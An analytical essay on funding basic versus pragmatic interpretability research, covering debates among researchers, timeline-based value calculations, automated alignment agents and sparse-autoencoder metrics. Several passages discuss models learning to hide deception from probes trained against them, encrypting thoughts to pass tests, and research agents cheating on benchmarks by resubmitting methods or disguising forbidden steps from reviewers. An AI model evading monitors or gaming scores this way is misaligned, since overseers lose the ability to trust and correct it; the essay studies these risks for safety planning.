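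Gao thinks understanding why a method works matters because artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably look very different from current models. A team with that understanding has a better chance of building a method that lasts, or at least of getting a warning before it fails. He compares the alternative to fixing a broken program by switching vaguely relevant settings on and off until it runs. He thinks people already know that many pragmatic methods will eventually break and are hoping the methods last long enough.

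Researchers can often get the warning without understanding the whole network. Smith and colleagues, for example, found and corrected the question-mark fault in their data without knowing how the rest of Gemma worked.

The argument also assumes that what researchers learn now will apply to future systems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* grants that foundational science may be the more robust choice for anyone who expects AGI to be wildly different from current systems, though it is hard to tell which findings will transfer. It suggests studying topics, such as superposition, that have stayed relevant for years across several kinds of network. Gao's critic thought many of the ambitious research programmes were more likely than pragmatic ones to remain useful for very different systems.

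A complete map of one model would lose much of its value when its developer replaced that model. General facts about how training produces mechanisms would stay useful longer, as would the methods for making such maps. A funder persuaded by Gao should therefore ask whether each basic project's findings would hold for future models.

### Models that learn to hide

A company with a good detector will be tempted to use it to improve the model. Suppose the company penalises the model during training whenever a probe finds signs of deception. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the penalty. The model may deceive less, or it may go on deceiving but represent the deception in a way that the probe misses. The penalty falls in both cases, and the company can't tell from the probe which has happened. Goodfire's method of training against cheating carries this risk.

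A second commenter on Gao's post used the problem to argue for ambitious interpretability. Many practical safety methods work by finding a signal of bad behaviour and optimising against it. The more a company relies on the signal, the more it encourages concealment, which may limit how useful any of these methods can be.

Companies can approach the ceiling more slowly by using the signal sparingly. For example, they can train ten models in different ways, without the probe, and keep the one that the probe flags least. This choice conveys at most log₂10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the probe. Training on the probe's output conveys some information with every example, perhaps millions of times, and pushes each weight in the direction that lowers the score. It therefore gives a model far more opportunity to learn to evade the probe than selection does. But if a company repeats the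 selection with each new generation, the pressure towards models that evade the probe will accumulate.

The commenter expected that ambitious interpretability could eventually achieve much more. Engineers who understood why a model deceived people could correct the cause instead of penalising the deception. A full explanation might also be harder to evade. A probe reads one direction in the activations, and a model can move information out of that direction. A full explanation has to account for everything the network does, so a computation that moved elsewhere would either appear in the explanation or leave a gap in it.

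Researchers would notice a gap left by concealed computation only if their explanation had hardly any other gaps. The explanations discussed in the 2023 dialogue left at least 2% of a model's performance unaccounted for, which is enough to include a lot of concealed computation. Sparse autoencoders also leave part of a model unexplained, and larger ones keep revealing concepts that smaller ones missed, according to Google DeepMind's manifesto. The ambitious programme therefore makes concealment difficult only when it is nearly complete. Concealment may be no harder in a network that researchers have half explained than in one they have only probed.

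Another commenter thought the danger was even greater, because an AI might encrypt its thoughts and comply with every test until it was too late. A probe trained on ordinary activations would not detect the encrypted thoughts. Tracing the whole computation would have a better chance of finding them, since the network must decrypt a thought somewhere before acting on it, though locating that place could be extremely hard.

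Companies could avoid much of the problem by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for audits. They could do this without understanding networks more deeply, but they would have to resist an obvious use for a detector that catches a model cheating, which is to train against it. That would be especially hard for a company whose customers are complaining. The strength of the concealment argument therefore depends partly on whether companies will keep these detectors out of training.

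The commenter guessed that people who want the field to leave ambitious work do not dispute that it could ultimately achieve more, but mostly doubt that it can succeed in time. The commenter considers a programme promising if it could lead somewhere in ten years, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, even if the research seems very limited now.

### Breakthroughs that nobody could have justified in advance

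Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objected to the way *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* tells researchers to choose problems. In the comments, he wrote that thinking about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had worked out their theories.

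Nanda and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They thought the most important insights might well come from undirected exploration. Their concern is that a researcher who has spent months on a hard idea without success could be close to a discovery or wasting her time. They think it is harder to tell which ideas deserve persistence than to persist.

One commenter proposed exempting researchers from the demand for a proxy task if they explained why one should be hard to find for their problem and why the work was worth continuing anyway. A reply accepted this but said the standard would be hard to meet. Newton might not have met it, since he would have had to describe the value of a theory he didn't yet have.

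A funder who stops asking for a path to impact still has to choose between applicants, and reputation is the obvious substitute. Hendrycks, who wanted the field to get less money, commented on the same post that the long dominance of ambitious interpretability was partly due to a "genius worship culture" around Olah. Someone else replied that a few people and ideas do have most of the impact, so the community should be careful not to stop appreciating them. Both could be right, in which case trusting exceptional researchers would produce some breakthroughs and some long, expensive mistakes.

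### What Ngo and Shah still dispute

Ngo also complained more broadly that a generation of AI safety researchers had become "marginalist" and given up on solving the problem. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements, so anyone who thinks they could be enough should generally favour them. He listed several methods that might prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring models' written reasoning, studying how reasoning models work, and AI control, which limits the harm that an untrustworthy model can do. He added that people might not know in advance that these methods had solved the problem.

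Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because it combined two complaints. Some people, he thought, no longer try to make models better aligned and mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Others do try, but they work like engineers when he would prefer them to work like scientists. He put nearly all of Shah's examples in this second group. He feared that pragmatic interpretability would start as this kind of engineering and drift into persuasion. For instance, research on stopping models from behaving differently in tests could help fix models or end up as a striking demonstration for officials.

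Ngo gave two signs of the science he wants: it could help people understand something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, people will know in advance. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes a great deal of what most people would call science, including a lot of academic work.

Some of the apparent disagreement between Ngo and Shah disappeared as they talked. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%, and he does not believe that everyone will die unless researchers first develop a deep theory of intelligence. Shah sees at least a 10% chance that any given part of the safety field, scientific or not, will make things worse, and he does not believe that engineering is always beneficial.

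Shah and Ngo still disagree about whether engineering-type safety work reduces risk on average. Shah thinks it does, substantially. Ngo is unsure whether much of it helps, does harm or has no net effect. Within AI safety, he considers only mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals) robustly good, or nearly so. He thinks engineering might succeed, but only with luck, which he would prefer not to depend on.

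Shah found it odd to doubt engineering while expecting a better than even chance of success. He thinks the chance of success in complicated situations usually follows a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x stands for everything that helps or hinders. The curve's slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and about 0.02 at p = 0.02, so the same small improvement in x raises the chance of success about twelve times as much at p = 0.6. Someone who thinks the world is near the middle of the curve should therefore expect many ordinary efforts to help. This is a reasonable challenge to Ngo, but it assumes that people can tell which efforts increase x, and much of Ngo's doubt is about whether they can.

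They may also differ about how to choose when the effects are uncertain, as Shah suspected. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by two. Another has a 10% chance of lowering it by 15 points and otherwise has no effect. On average, the first lowers the risk by 2.2 points and the second by 1.5, but only the second is sure to do no harm. Someone who wants the largest expected benefit would pick the first, while someone who insists on robustly positive work would pick the second.

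Little of Ngo and Shah's disagreement is about interpretability itself. Ngo called pragmatic interpretability significantly more principled than most of the work he was criticising, and Shah's defence of incremental progress is compatible with funding basic research as part of a wider effort. Shah does not refute Ngo's first point, though. Even if most progress is incremental, requiring every project to state its path to impact could exclude the few projects that are not incremental.

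### Understanding for its own sake

Some defenders of basic interpretability want it mainly for reasons other than safety. At a workshop in December 2025, organisers asked David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, for his opinion of Nanda's post. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) divides his laboratory's questions into three kinds. The first kind concerns the gap between what a model outputs and what it represents internally, where lie detectors would be useful. The second concerns how people could learn from AI systems and keep understanding the world, and he thinks these questions are the most important and too rare. The third kind is scientific, such as what thinking, belief and meaning are, and his talk defended these questions.

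Bau's example is Galileo, who had a commercially and militarily useful telescope and pointed it at the sky for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo had struggled for years with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The revised example supports giving researchers time for deep, carefully chosen questions. It offers less support for open-ended exploration, and Bau said he did not mean to recommend "idle random musings".

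A safety philanthropy could agree with everything Bau says and still decline to fund the research, because learning what belief is may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. That reason doesn't apply to a national science agency, so his argument is a good one for public science budgets, whether or not basic research ever produces a safety tool.

### How far reverse engineering has come

The arguments that rely on full or nearly full understanding hold only if someone can get close to it. Gao points to what has changed since 2022, when researchers published a circuit for a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation covered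 more than 1,500. It also left out the network's other main components, the MLP layers, which process the information at each word separately.

Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI have since trained weight-sparse models, in which almost all the weights are zero. Each part of such a network connects to only a few others, so researchers have far fewer connections to trace. In these models they can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. One such behaviour is closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model detects the opening quotation mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies this information to the point where the quoted text ends. Gao says that a day's work is often enough to understand such a circuit fully.

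The OpenAI team also tested its circuits somewhat more strictly. To find out whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the model can still do the task. Averages taken from sentences that all resemble the task preserve hints, such as that a name should come next. The OpenAI team instead averaged over the full range of training text, which removes most of those hints. Gao concedes that this is still weaker than full causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap activations wherever their explanation implies that a swap should make no difference.

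Much of the 250-fold reduction, from 1,500 channels to six, may come from the choice of network. The 2022 team explained a network that other people had trained for ordinary purposes, while OpenAI trained new networks specially to be easier to explain. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better researchers have become at explaining existing networks. Gao acknowledges the difficulty but guesses that his team can extend the method to existing models. One idea is to tie a sparse model's internal representations to those of an ordinary model on a narrow range of text.

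Even within the sparse models, a randomly chosen neuron is generally much harder to interpret than the neurons in the circuits the team isolated. Gao also accepts that the method cannot scale to the most advanced models. He hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and to use what he learns to build an interpretable GPT-2. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to use at the frontier.

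In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, released AlgZoo, a much less encouraging set of networks. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, which would fit on a few printed pages, and is trained on a simple task such as finding the second-largest number in a short list. The largest model that the centre believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, it had not fully explained one with 432.

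The AlgZoo and sparse-circuit results are compatible, because the OpenAI team explained selected behaviours in networks designed to be easier to understand, whereas the Alignment Research Center wanted to explain whole networks that weren't designed that way. The sparse models are far larger than anything in AlgZoo, so size is evidently not the only obstacle. One commenter on Gao's post proposed that the field return to one-layer models, understand them completely, and then move on to two layers and four. AlgZoo suggests that completely understanding even one-layer models could take a long time.

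The difficulty can't be scaled up directly from 432 parameters to hundreds of billions, because a tiny network has to squeeze a task into very few parts and may use them in stranger ways than a large one. Cammarata's later estimate that most neurons in an ordinary language model have one main function, if it holds up, is a reason for some optimism about large models that weren't trained to be interpretable. But knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing how the neurons work together, which the Alignment Research Center was unable to work out. For now, the technical record favours explaining chosen behaviours and gives little support to the hope of completely explaining a frontier model.

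### Could basic research also speed up AI?

If researchers learn how networks work, other people can use the knowledge to build more powerful ones. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, lists cases in which this has happened. The essay uses them to defend the field against the charge that it has contributed nothing to AI's progress, but they can also serve as evidence that interpretability research has side effects.

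In one case, a discovery about the inside of one kind of network became a design goal for another. Researchers found induction heads, the components that continue patterns, in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Transformers can look back at every earlier word. State-space models, an alternative that takes less computation, instead keep a running summary of the text, and early versions were bad at recalling what had followed a word the last time it appeared. The designers of a state-space model called H3 identified this weakness with small tests modelled on induction heads, then added components that could recall and compare earlier words. The essay says that induction heads also led to improvements in a later model, BASED.

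Studying how image models work has also led to better ones. Researchers noticed that some vision transformers were using unimportant background patches as scratch space for their calculations. Giving the networks a few extra slots for this purpose, called register tokens, improved their performance. As early as 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for examining an image classifier to find a design that beat the best existing results.

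These cases show that spillovers happen, but not that they are large. They come from an essay defending the field, so they are naturally successes, and its author's claim that the list could be very long doesn't show how much each one mattered. Neither H3 nor BASED became the standard design for leading language models. Companies can also make a model more capable with more data and computing power, without knowing how it works inside. An extra interpretability researcher probably speeds up AI a little, but much less than they would by joining a team that trains models.

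Near-term work has the same side effect. Venhoff and Arcuschin's work with the word "Wait" made a base model reason better, and Goodfire sells tools that make its customers' models perform better. Moving money from basic to near-term research would not remove the problem, so anyone worried about spillovers should consider what a particular project might reveal and whether to publish it.

The worry would become more serious if the ambitious programme succeeded. *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?* raises the possibility that an AI could use interpretability tools on itself. An AI that could see what each of its parts did might be able to redesign them. Partial tools such as probes are much less useful for this, so full understanding, which would help safety the most, could also speed up AI the most.

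One commenter on the manifesto argued to Ngo that curiosity had been the main driver of AI progress until perhaps the last few years, so encouraging more of it could be dangerous. Ngo replied that researchers in the field's first decades were trying to understand cognition. With the rise of deep learning, and especially of very large models, they put that aim on hold and pursued scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that such a theory is easy to fit to the past. If he is right, today's powerful and poorly understood models came more from the demand for measurable results than from curiosity.

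## Do short timelines count against long-term research?

People who think a full understanding of neural networks would be extremely valuable may still doubt that it can come in time. Research that matures after powerful AI arrives can't help anyone prepare for it. On this argument, if powerful AI is three years away and a project needs eight, its researchers should work on something else.

Some people in AI safety already give this advice. Writing for 80,000 Hours in October 2026, Wiblin asked staff at AI companies whether events had overtaken their projects. He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He told staff to move immediately if their current project wasn't their best chance to delay this or to keep it from going badly wrong.

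Forecasters disagree by decades about how much time is left, partly because they are forecasting different events. One participant in the forum discussion *Broad Timelines* gives AI about a 25% chance of fully automating AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Others have argued that AI that can do nearly all human work is several decades away, because they doubt that better software alone can speed up AI development enough and expect physical tasks to stay hard for machines.

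These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because hijacked computers could cause enormous damage years before any AI could run a factory. A research planner still has to decide which event would make her result too late.

### The value of a project at each arrival date

A project's value depends on how likely each arrival date is, how likely the result is to be ready by then, and how much it would be worth:

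V = Σ p(t) × r(t) × w(t)

Here p(t) is the chance that powerful AI arrives in t years, r(t) is the chance that the result is ready by then, and w(t) is what the result is worth in that case. The sum covers every possible date. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends a similar calculation, which combines the probability of each timeline with "leverage", the impact a strategy would have if that timeline were correct.

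Suppose a funder must choose between two projects. All the figures here are invented. Powerful AI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2 years, a 30% chance of arriving in 5 years and a 40% chance of arriving in 15 years. The near-term project always succeeds, but its result loses value as companies replace the models it works on. The basic project takes eight years and has a 10% chance of success. Success is worth 10, assuming the understanding carries over to the new systems, so the project is worth 1 on average if there is time to finish it.

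| Powerful AI arrives in | Chance | Near-term project | Basic project taking 8 years | Basic project taking 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 30% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 years | 40% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total value | | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The near-term project wins by 0.53 to 0.40, but that lead is too small to be decisive. The basic project would win if its chance of success were a little over 13% instead of 10%, and nobody can estimate the odds of a scientific breakthrough that precisely. It would also win if the chance of the latest date were above about 48%, with the rest split equally between the earlier dates. An eight-year project also fits within the ten years that Google DeepMind's team allows for its research to pay off, so only people who are fairly confident in short timelines can rule out such a project on that basis.

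Shortening the project matters more than any of these adjustments. If AI systems did much of the work and it took four years, the result would also be ready for an arrival in year five, and the project's value would rise to 0.70. (Cutting eight years to six would add nothing, but only because the example has no arrival dates between years 5 and 15.)

But AI systems that can speed up basic research would presumably speed up AI development too. Amodei thinks this has been happening since roughly summer 2026. 80,000 Hours, summarising a redacted report by the evaluation organisation METR, described Anthropic's AI as helping to build its successor twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose this changes the chances of the three dates to 50%, 30% and 20%. The four-year basic project is then worth 0.50 and the near-term one 0.69, so the near-term project is again worth more. AI labour strengthens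 the case for basic research only if it shortens the research by more than it brings the deadline forward.

People also disagree about how valuable a result is at each date. The participant in *Broad Timelines* thinks work aimed at short timelines has more leverage because fewer people are preparing for them, a future that resembles the present is easier to prepare for, and the risk is higher, so there is more harm to prevent. In the example, doubling the value of every result in the two-year case would raise the near-term project to 0.83 and leave the basic one at 0.40.

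Forethought accepts that points like these are important, but says in a note (also posted on a forum as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*) that they leave out major advantages of longer timelines, as well as the expected value of the future. Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good, and how likely that is may depend on how quickly AI arrived.

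### Handing unfinished research to AI

In the table, the basic project counts for nothing if powerful AI arrives before the project is finished. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, rejects that assumption. When AI systems become good enough to do safety research, somebody will have to tell them what to work on, and a half-finished research programme would give them something to complete. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter. Nesov therefore thinks it can be reasonable to work on problems that would take people decades, even for someone who expects powerful AI sooner than that.

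He was thinking mainly of agent foundations and decision theory, which he contrasted with interpretability of language models. He thought interpretability was more likely to have uses soon. That is a fair description of probes and steering vectors, but the attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks looks more like the research he wanted to defend.

The example can account for this by giving the unfinished basic project some value in the two cases where time runs out. Those cases have a combined chance of 60%, so the basic project has a higher expected value than the near-term one if unfinished work is worth more than about 0.22, where a project that has time to finish is worth 1.

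Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, thought unfinished work would be worth less than that. He agreed that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make long-term research ten times less useful. Unfinished work would then be worth 0.1, and the basic project's total would be 0.46, still below 0.53. He also suspected that researchers who already do long-term work find Nesov's argument convenient.

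His other worry was that a flawed research programme might entrench bad ideas. Superposition, the mixing of concepts that researchers hoped to undo with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), may already be an example in interpretability. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata now argues that researchers, including himself, misread the main evidence for it. If he is right, an AI that had taken over the field's plans in 2024 could have used a lot of computing power on a badly posed problem, though it might also have noticed the mistake sooner than people did.

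David Manheim supported Nesov for a different reason. Human-level AI might arrive long before superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities, and methods that keep human-level AI safe may not work on superintelligence. Research that comes too late for human-level AI could still be in time for superintelligence.

### Could basic research wait?

If AI will soon let people do research with few resources, researchers could do near-term work now and leave the basic questions until later. Nikola Jurkovic suggested something similar in a reply to Nesov, saying that people should delay projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes few resources compared with other kinds of work.

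How much a team loses by waiting depends on how much AI speeds up the research. Suppose the basic project would take people eight years, but in two years AI systems start doing the work three times as fast. A team that starts today does two years' worth of the work before then and the remaining six years' worth in another two years, so it finishes four years from now. A team that first spends two years on near-term problems then does all eight years' worth in 8/3 years and finishes about 4.7 years from now. Both are ready if powerful AI arrives in five years, and the team that waited also has two years of near-term results.

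If AI is only 2.5 times as fast, the team that starts today finishes at year 4.4, while the team that waits finishes at year 5.2, which is too late. Waiting is therefore a bet that AI researchers will become very good well before the deadline. If they arrive late or disappoint, the team that waited can't recover the two years it lost.

Waiting for AI to do the work makes most sense for repetitive interpretability tasks, such as labelling millions of features. It makes less sense for deciding what counts as a good explanation, because people will need to know that before they can judge the AI's results.

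Some research has to start early because its data take years to collect. Another of Nesov's commenters gave the example of ageing research, where AI will be able to do more if people have already followed their subjects for a long time. Interpretability has few experiments like that, since a researcher can run the same model a thousand times in an afternoon. Most of the delay before useful results therefore comes from labour and thought, which AI might speed up.

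Somebody also has to choose to finish the work. Jurkovic expected a company's AI researchers to pursue only what its leaders, or AI systems those leaders trust, considered worthwhile. He concluded that people with long-term research programmes should build credibility now. John Wentworth replied that company leaders would matter little, since outsiders could use publicly available models for their own research. Lucas Teixeira objected that companies have far more computing power and might keep most of it for themselves.

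For basic interpretability, Jurkovic's worry has become more pressing since Anthropic's team turned away from the goal of full understanding. A university could still use publicly available AI agents to study an open model, as Wentworth would suggest. Studying a company's newest model this way would be much harder because the university can't see its activations.

Another research programme already plans for AI to take over its work. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, describes research on ways for AI systems to bargain that would leave no party worse off. He expects advanced AI will most likely be better placed than people to apply these ideas, so his plans consider early decisions that could make the ideas unusable later. His wider agenda also includes preparing for AI to do the research.

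Researchers in basic interpretability could apply the same test and ask which problems AI won't be able to fix later. For instance, if the industry settled on a kind of network that is much harder to interpret, cheap AI research labour might come too late to change that.

### Which safety work can AI do already?

AI agents can now do some safety research well, at least when they can check their success against a benchmark. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in smaller open models. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users who are wrong.

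Four agents first surveyed the existing research on each fault. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results and reuse the code. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

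share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose to test further kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

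Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience. The researchers were asked to propose methods and had up to eight hours for each. They proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues put each agent's use of the model at $4 an hour, so five agents would cost about $128 for that time, not counting the processors. A researcher who used all eight hours was paid $1,200.

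The comparison was unfair, and Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Still, the agents did useful work very cheaply.

In a smaller trial, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours preparing training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the agent had been working to improve the model's score on that same audit, which covered only those faults.

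The study is also a partial test of Nesov's argument. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. But the agents in both sets had read the survey of earlier research. In a trial on sycophancy, agents closed 20.7% of the gap without the survey and 29.4% with it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

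The agents' methods against jailbreaks borrowed from interpretability by editing the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, which Arditi and colleagues had described in 2024. The agents gained little from one person's suggestion but used years of published research. That fits Nesov's claim fairly well, because he was defending whole lines of research. It also adds to Charbel-Raphaël's worry, because for each fault the agents mostly settled on whatever method dominated the literature.

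### Research without a clear score

Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why this could be dangerous. Even a well-meaning AI could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody spots, and developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to make safe. Bowkis and colleagues leave aside deliberate sabotage by the AI and research that openly fails.

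Errors are easier to catch when the work has a score and clear rules. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents copied the format of a benchmark in the training data or disguised a forbidden step from the reviewer. An agent that gave a neat but wrong account of a circuit might not break any rule, so its error would be harder to catch.

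Interpretability research has already had errors of this sort without any cheating. AI models gave many SAE features shallow or wrong labels. An agent told to improve an SAE's reconstruction of a model's activations could also succeed while missing most of the true features.

AI won't necessarily do applied research first and basic research later. It has progressed very quickly in mathematics, which is about as far from a product as research can be. *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter by thezvi, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

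Nobody has a tool that checks explanations of neural networks the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Researchers come closest with tiny networks, where they can test whether an explanation of a model with 432 parameters predicts what the model does. Even then, someone has to decide what makes an explanation better than a copy of the network, which would predict its behaviour perfectly. AI might therefore make rapid progress in explaining small networks well before anyone can trust its explanation of a large one.

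If AI takes over the well-scored tasks first, people doing those tasks now will contribute less than they seem to. Suppose, in the invented example, that AI agents would deliver the near-term result by year five anyway. The human team's project then makes a difference only if powerful AI arrives in two years, so its value falls to 0.30. The basic project still takes eight years, but at 0.40 it is now the better choice.

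This applies only to some near-term work, though. When Lindsey's team investigates why a model attacked someone's computers, no benchmark contains the answer. Chen and colleagues make the related point that, for new and rare faults, the agents have nothing to improve until somebody writes a test. A researcher who wants to avoid competing with AI could do basic science, but she could also investigate incidents or design those tests.

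### Amodei's race

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), took short timelines as a reason to do more interpretability. He expected that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, while the MRI-like scan he hoped for was five to ten years away. He called this a race and wanted the scan to arrive sooner and the powerful AI later, rather than for people to give up on the scan because it would come too late.

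He asked other companies, universities and independent researchers to put more effort into interpretability so that it would mature sooner. He also wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

Amodei didn't think the race was all or nothing, because each advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. In the formula, this means that a research programme can have some value at every date. That is plausible for finding faults but less so for ruling out hidden deception, which could be in the parts of a model not yet explained. By 2025 Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, at most about 3% of the billion or more concepts that Amodei thought even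 a small model might contain.

The essay also set Anthropic a target that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". As of December 2026, published results are still well short of this. Anthropic's tools have revealed models' unspoken suspicions that they were being tested, and have helped AI agents find faults that researchers had planted. But to show that its tools detect most problems, Anthropic would need to know roughly how many problems its models have, including those that no other method has found. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei's own proposals still treat interpretability as needing more time and its methods as limited.

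Anthropic's team may still have kept the target when it changed its priorities, because the target is about detecting problems, and monitoring serves that more directly than trying to explain every part of a network. Urgency like Amodei's is a good reason to spend more on interpretability as a whole. But if he was right about the dates, most of the extra money should go to work that can produce results within a year or two, which is roughly the kind of work Lindsey's team has now chosen.

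### What a slowdown would change

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that current models are worth studying closely, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if people used it to advance alignment.

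A delay helps a research project only if the project would otherwise have finished too late by no more than the length of the delay. In the invented example, a two-year slowdown moves the arrival dates to 4, 7 and 17 years. The eight-year basic project still finishes after the first two dates, so its value stays at 0.40. The four-year version is now ready in every case, and its value rises from 0.70 to 1.

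The forecast in *Broad Timelines* gives a five-year project a 50% chance of finishing before AI fully automates its own development. If the risk between two and a half and five years is spread evenly, it is about ten percentage points a year, so a two-year slowdown in AI development would raise the project's chance of finishing in time to about 70%. A 20-year project would probably gain much less, because on this forecast full automation is fairly unlikely to come just before the project ends.

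So far, the committed delays are much shorter than a year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He assumes six more generations of AI before it reaches a critical level, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days and raise the five-year project's chance of finishing in time by about two percentage points.

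Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* puts at 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, the waits would add up to 12 to 18 months and raise the chance by 10 to 15 percentage points. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies could do other useful work while they waited.

Anthropic's short wait might also help because its rule covers only research aimed at making AI more capable. For two weeks, safety researchers could use the new model while capability researchers could not. In the formula, that would speed up safety research without bringing the deadline forward. Two weeks is very little time, but a longer wait that also exempted safety research could meaningfully increase the amount of basic research done before powerful AI arrives.

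A funder also has to consider whether a large slowdown will happen. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed with Amodei about the need to pace development. But *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto concluded that a slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

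Even if it did, basic research would have to compete for the extra time. Amodei's four priorities for that time are better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. Companies could spend all of it on urgent work in those areas and still follow his plan.

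## How do metrics, benchmarks and peer review steer the field?

Extra time helps basic research only if researchers can tell which projects are working, and they can't measure understanding directly. A team that wants to know how a network works has to measure a proxy, such as how closely a small network can copy a large one's activations. Other teams then compare their results with that number. A student who beats it can publish a paper, which helps her get a job or a grant, and the next student tries to beat her result. All of them may be acting sensibly, but the field can still spend years improving a number that no longer tracks what people wanted to know. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

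### The score that sparse autoencoders competed on

Designers of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly compared them on sparsity and reconstruction error. Sparsity, written L0, is the average number of features active at once. A lower L0 gives a person fewer features to read. Reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the model's activations and the SAE's version of them. An SAE can usually reduce its error by using more features, so researchers compare errors at the same L0.

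Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the model represents French with the first and anger with the second. An angry French sentence produces (3, 4). An SAE with one feature for each concept reproduces this exactly, with an L0 of 2. If it can use only one feature, its best reconstruction is (0, 4), which keeps anger, drops French and has a squared error of 9. Another SAE has learned a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8). At strength 5, that feature gives (3, 4) exactly, with an L0 of 1. This second SAE scores better, but its feature combines French and anger in a fixed proportion, so a person looking for a French feature won't find one.

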